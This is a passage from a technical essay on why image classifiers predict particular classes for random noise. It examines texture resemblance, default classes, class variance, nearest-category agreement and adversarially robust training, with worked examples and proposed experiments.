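Nearly all of these objects have a surface with fine, repeated detail. A network that averages its final features over all positions could plausibly confuse such surfaces with static, because its last layer receives information about how much of each local pattern the picture contains but little about where. Static contains small edges of every orientation across the whole picture, and a close-up of chain mail roughly does too.

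Menn and colleagues noticed the common property only after seeing the winners, and it is easier to find one that way. The evidence would be more convincing if people first rated all 1,000 classes for fine texture. If they rated 100 classes as finely textured, four winners drawn at random would all be among them only once in 10,000 tries. The four networks also had different winners although they learned the same classes. The dataset may therefore supply several suitable classes, while the architecture or the random starting weights may determine which one wins.

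Other results fit the texture explanation less well. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Inception-v4 assigned its highest mean probability on noise to "kite", followed by "envelope" at 0.031. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, often photographed against an empty sky, and an envelope is mostly blank paper. The five highest classes together had a mean probability of 0.196, compared with 0.005 if probability were split evenly among all classes. These are average probabilities, not counts of predictions, but this later Inception network doesn't seem to predict "chain mail" nearly every time, as BN-Inception did.

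The same work tested Inception-v4 on 11 Jackson Pollock paintings, which are covered in dripped and tangled lines. The network classified seven of them with a probability above 0.5, as "coil", "ant", "poncho", "spider web" or "rapeseed". Tangled lines can resemble a coil or a spider web. The paintings differ enough from each other to resemble several classes, whereas a thousand samples of static all have much the same texture.

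Networks can also differ widely in how much they concentrate their answers on the same images. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* tested ImageNet networks on a million noise images made from small striped patches. The patches were mixed in proportions learned from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the images had some photograph-like structure. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each assigned all million images to just one of the 1,000 classes. DenseNet-201 used two classes, VGG-19 used six and ResNet-152 used 436. The paper doesn't name the winning classes, so it is unclear whether they were textures.

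Static made of independent pixels has equal strength at every scale, from single-pixel speckle to broad blotches, while photographs vary mostly at coarse scales. To test the role of texture, a researcher could blur the static by increasing amounts, restore its contrast each time and record the predictions. If fine texture causes the "chain mail" predictions, they should change to a class with softer or larger patterns as the blur increases.

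Geirhos and colleagues' experiments with degraded photographs suggest that resemblance to a class's training images affects which class a classifier over-predicts. ResNet-152 over-predicted "bottle" under uniform noise, which adds fine speckle, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which keeps the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail. Texture can also affect other kinds of output. For example, Kang and colleagues' age model may have treated speckle as wrinkles.

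### Recognising a class by what is missing

Resemblance may not be needed if the network recognises one class by its features and another by the absence of those features. Menn and colleagues call the second kind a "complementary class". They suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that a network has trouble finding features specific to them, so it learns to use these labels for whatever it can't identify as something else. For ImageNet, they propose that the network starts from classes made of simple grids and squares and moves to another class only when it finds further information. They did not test either idea.

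A small example shows how such a default could arise. Let D measure how many dog features a picture contains and C how many cat features. One network might compute

lead of cat over dog = 4 − D

with D at 0 for cats and 8 for dogs. Another might compute

lead of cat over dog = C − D

with C at 4 for cats and D at 4 for dogs, and each at zero for the other animal. Both have a lead of +4 on every cat and −4 on every dog, so both have the same training loss of 0.018 per image, and the loss gives no reason to choose between them. But for a picture with neither kind of feature, the network that looks only for dogs answers "cat" with a probability of 98%, and the one that looks for both has a tie.

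Dai's two-class networks are consistent with this. In both, noise went to the class that wasn't "dog", and the objects most often classified as dogs were the ones that look most like dogs. But two networks are weak evidence, because noise would go to the other class in both networks one time in four by chance.

The constant 4 in the example is a kind of accumulated constant, so this explanation overlaps with the fallback on constants. It also gives a possible reason why the constants would favour one class in balanced data. If dogs have a few reliable features and cats don't, it may be easier to learn the dog features and label everything else "cat".

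### Why a varied class can win far from the data

A class that varies a lot has another advantage on unfamiliar images. *Cautious Deep Learning* points out that a classifier compares the classes only with each other, so even when an image is extremely unlikely under every class, it picks the class under which the image is least unlikely. The classifier can then assign most of image space to a few classes with high confidence, even though there is no training data there.

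Suppose that a network's features are 100 numbers, that those of each class follow a normal distribution around a centre, and that the two classes are equally common. The frogs have a standard deviation of 1 in every feature and the birds 1.2. For an image at a distance r from both centres, the lead in log-probability is

lead of bird over frog = ½ × r² × (1 − 1/1.2²) − 100 × ln 1.2

A typical frog is about 10 from the frog centre, and at r = 10 "frog" leads by 3 logits. At r = 12, the typical distance of a bird from the bird centre, "bird" leads by 3.8 logits. At r = 20 it leads by 43, so the classifier is almost certain of "bird" in every direction, although the image is far outside the range of both classes.

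This result could link the variety of cats and birds to how often classifiers predict those classes for noise. It is only a calculation, though, and a real network doesn't have to learn the spread of each class. *Cautious Deep Learning* also fitted different classifiers to measurements of three species of iris. A support vector machine, which draws its boundaries from the most difficult training points, assigned nearly the whole plane to one species. A nearest-neighbour classifier divided the plane into two large areas with an endless strip between them. Both classifiers were trained on the same flowers, so the data alone did not determine which species was predicted far from the training points.

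One could test this idea in a network by measuring how much each class's features vary and checking whether the network predicts the most varied class most often on noise. A stronger test would be to change the training data by limiting the bird pictures to a few similar species in similar poses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and see whether the network then predicts another class most often on noise.

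### Testing presence against absence

To find out whether "cat" is a default, a researcher can remove the evidence for both classes and look at what remains. One simple measure places the lead of cat over dog on an empty picture between its averages for real cats and real dogs:

position = (lead on empty picture − average lead on dogs) ÷ (average lead on cats − average lead on dogs)

A position of 1 means the network responds to an empty picture as it does to a cat, so "cat" is the default. A position of 0 means the same for "dog", and 0.5 means the network needs positive evidence for either. The two networks in the example have positions of 1 and 0.5. The easiest empty picture to use is plain grey, but it is unlike the training images, so it would be sensible to repeat the measurement on photographs with the animal edited out and the background filled in.

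Several inputs together can separate a default from a resemblance in texture:

| Input | Prediction if "cat" is the default | Prediction if static resembles cat fur |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Cat | Cat |
| Plain grey | Cat | Could be either |
| Static with its fine detail blurred away | Cat | May change |
| Dog photograph with the dog removed | Cat | Depends on the background |

Another test is to train a two-class network on every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, 45 networks per seed, and give them all the same noise. If networks recognise dogs by the presence of dog features, whatever the other class is, they should assign the noise to the other class in all nine pairings that include "dog". The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 512. The pairings would also show whether the classes have a fixed order. If the networks choose "bird" over every other class, the combination of classes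 isn't needed to explain why Dai's ten-class network favours "bird".

Averaging noise images by their predicted class is an imperfect test of this resemblance. *White Noise Analysis* trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and gave it a million noise images, most of which it classified as "8". The paper suggests that an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. The researchers then averaged the noise images in each class, and the averages for 0 to 7 looked recognisably like those digits. The network classified all the averages correctly except the one for "8", which it classified as "2".

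It is tempting to conclude that noise became an "8" by lacking the features of other digits. But the averages of all the groups have to combine to the average of all noise, which is plain grey. If "8" has a share s of the predictions, then

average of "8" noise − grey = −((1 − s) ÷ s) × (average of all other noise − grey)

When 8s make up 90% of the training images, the average for "8" is the negative of the other digits' combined average, at one ninth of the strength. It would look unlike an 8 in either case. With only two classes, the two averages are always negatives of each other, so this method cannot distinguish presence from absence.

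The averages do show that resemblance affects which noise images go to which class. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* used them as templates and assigned each real test image to the template it matched best, with an accuracy of 25.8% on MNIST and 23.7% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. Noise that a network labels "horse" must therefore contain, on average, a faint trace of what distinguishes horses. But this explains why noise images get different labels, and a network's preference for one class depends mainly on what the images have in common.

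### Nearest-category generalisation

For objects and corrupted photographs, resemblance is easier to measure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, compared a network's answer for each unfamiliar image with the label of the most similar training image. Yang and colleagues published the work in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. They define

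nearest-category accuracy = share of OOD images for which the predicted class equals the label of the nearest training image

An image from an unseen class has no correct label in the list, so this is not accuracy in the usual sense. The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values or their features.

Yang and colleagues left one class out of the training data, trained a network on the rest and tested it on the missing class. They did this for all ten MNIST digits and for three classes from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (sorted into 20 broad groups) and a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the averages. TRADES and adversarial training are two ways of making a network resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to its input images.

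| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 11% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Pixels, ordinary training | 49% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| Pixels, TRADES | 59% | 34% | 29% | 4% |
| Pixels, adversarial training | 60% | 36% | 26% | 4% |
| Features, ordinary training | 50% | 82% | 66% | 12% |
| Features, TRADES | 58% | 82% | 72% | 16% |

Agreement was always higher than uniform guessing would give, but for photographs and ordinary training, the nearest image in pixels usually had a different label from the one the network predicted. Agreement also varied a lot between classes. An ordinary network's prediction matched the nearest neighbour's label for 76% of unseen 4s, which often look like 9s, but for only 27% of unseen 1s.

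The high figures for features are less surprising given that Yang and colleagues trained the second network on features from a classifier that had been trained on the known classes. Such features place images of the same class close together. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbour in feature space gave the right label for 88% to 89% of ordinary test images, so a network that uses the same features should often agree with the nearest neighbour's label.

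Nearest-category accuracy also doesn't measure whether a network prefers one class. Yang and colleagues recorded the winning class for every image but published only the rate of agreement, not each class's share. A preference can also produce agreement. Suppose a network labels 60% of unseen planes "ship" and 30% "bird", while 50% of the nearest neighbours are ships and 40% are birds. Even if the network's label for an image is unrelated to that image's neighbour, the two agree at least 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 42% of the time. The study compared its result with guessing every class equally often, which doesn't account for this. One could instead shuffle the neighbours' labels among the images and measure agreement again. Only agreement above that level would show that individual resemblance matters.

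Yang and colleagues found that the network classified corrupted photographs correctly more often when it agreed with the nearest neighbour. Under the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 66% of the images on which they agreed and 27% of the others. Clearer images are probably easier for both, so this doesn't mean that following the nearest neighbour improves accuracy.

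### What adversarially robust training changes

Adversarially robust training makes a network give the same answer for every small change to a training image. TRADES adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + β × (largest change in the output within a distance r of the image)

The weight β sets how much the penalty counts. During training, the computer searches for the change within distance r that alters the output most, then adjusts the network to reduce the effect. Ordinary adversarial training is similar, but it trains the network directly on such altered images.

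This raised nearest-category accuracy in nearly all of Yang and colleagues' comparisons with unseen classes. On corrupted images, a TRADES network had higher agreement in pixel space than the ordinary one for all 255 combinations of dataset, corruption and strength. Under the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the TRADES network had 38% agreement and 68% accuracy, compared with 22% and 36% for the ordinary one. The differences were small in feature space. Other researchers' CIFAR-10 networks showed the same pattern, though it depended on the radius r. Agreement was higher than in the ordinary network for 88 of 90 combinations of corruption and strength with r = 1, but for only 51 with r = 0.25.

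Unfamiliar images lie outside the radius r that training has smoothed, so falling within it cannot be the explanation. In CIFAR-10 pixel distance, r was usually 2, while even ordinary test images were on average 9.2 from their nearest training image. Yang and colleagues also searched for the nearest altered image that changed each network's answer. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the unseen-class images were as close to their nearest training image as this altered image was. A robust network can therefore keep the same answer through a large change towards a natural image, even though a much smaller change in a carefully chosen direction alters it.

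Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to the inductive bias of robust networks, meaning the kind of solution that training tends to find, but this doesn't fully explain it. A likely reason is that robust training makes faint, fine patterns useless. A distance of 2 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that must ignore every such change has to rely on larger differences in brightness and colour. These differences also account for most of the pixel distance between two photographs, so the network and the nearest neighbour use more of the same information.

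The shape of the smoothed region also matters, but not consistently. Yang and colleagues tried regions that extend further where no image of another class is near. When deer were left out of CIFAR-10, the largest of these regions raised agreement to 42%, compared with 36% for TRADES and 22% for ordinary training. When planes were left out, TRADES did better. Accuracy on the known classes fell sharply in both experiments. In the deer experiment, it was 89% with ordinary training, 64% with TRADES and 48% with the larger regions.

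### What lies nearest to static

If robust networks behave more like nearest-neighbour classifiers, one might hope that they would spread their answers to noise over many classes. The geometry suggests otherwise. Measure all pixel values from their average, so that plain grey is zero. The squared distance between a noise image and a training image is

squared distance = (length of noise)² + (length of training image)² − 2 × (noise · training image)

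Every noise sample has nearly the same length, and its dot product with any photograph is close to zero because noise doesn't resemble any particular image. The nearest training image is therefore the one with the smallest length, which is the flattest and greyest. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, it is about 19.6 from a typical CIFAR-10 photograph with the same standard deviation, and about 14.1 from a nearly uniform one with a standard deviation of 0.05. Chance similarities between the noise and a photograph are far too small to make up the difference. All noise samples therefore have the same few nearest neighbours, and if these show birds or planes in an empty grey sky, the nearest class is always "bird" or "plane".

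The distances that Yang and colleagues measured on corrupted CIFAR-10 images follow the same geometry. The strongest contrast reduction lowered the average distance to the nearest training image from 9.2 to 3.4, and the strongest fog lowered it to 6.5, while the strongest Gaussian noise raised it to 10.6. Fog therefore makes images harder to recognise but moves them closer to the training data in pixels, presumably because they approach its palest and flattest images. On ImageNet, those could include pictures of steam, which would fit the "geyser" answers that Nielen and colleagues reported. One could test this with data that are already public, by counting the labels of the training images nearest to static and fog and comparing those counts with how often the network predicts each class.

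Training on very noisy pictures seems to lead to a still simpler comparison. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) studied fully connected networks trained on digits, clothing and Japanese characters with Gaussian noise at a strength of 0.97. Averaged over many networks, the logits for clean test pictures closely matched a formula based on each class's average training picture. For such a network, a researcher can define resemblance exactly and calculate it in advance. Average pictures are much less informative for photographs, however. In *White Noise Analysis*, matching test images to the class averages correctly classified 63.1% of MNIST digits but only 28.7% of CIFAR-10 images.
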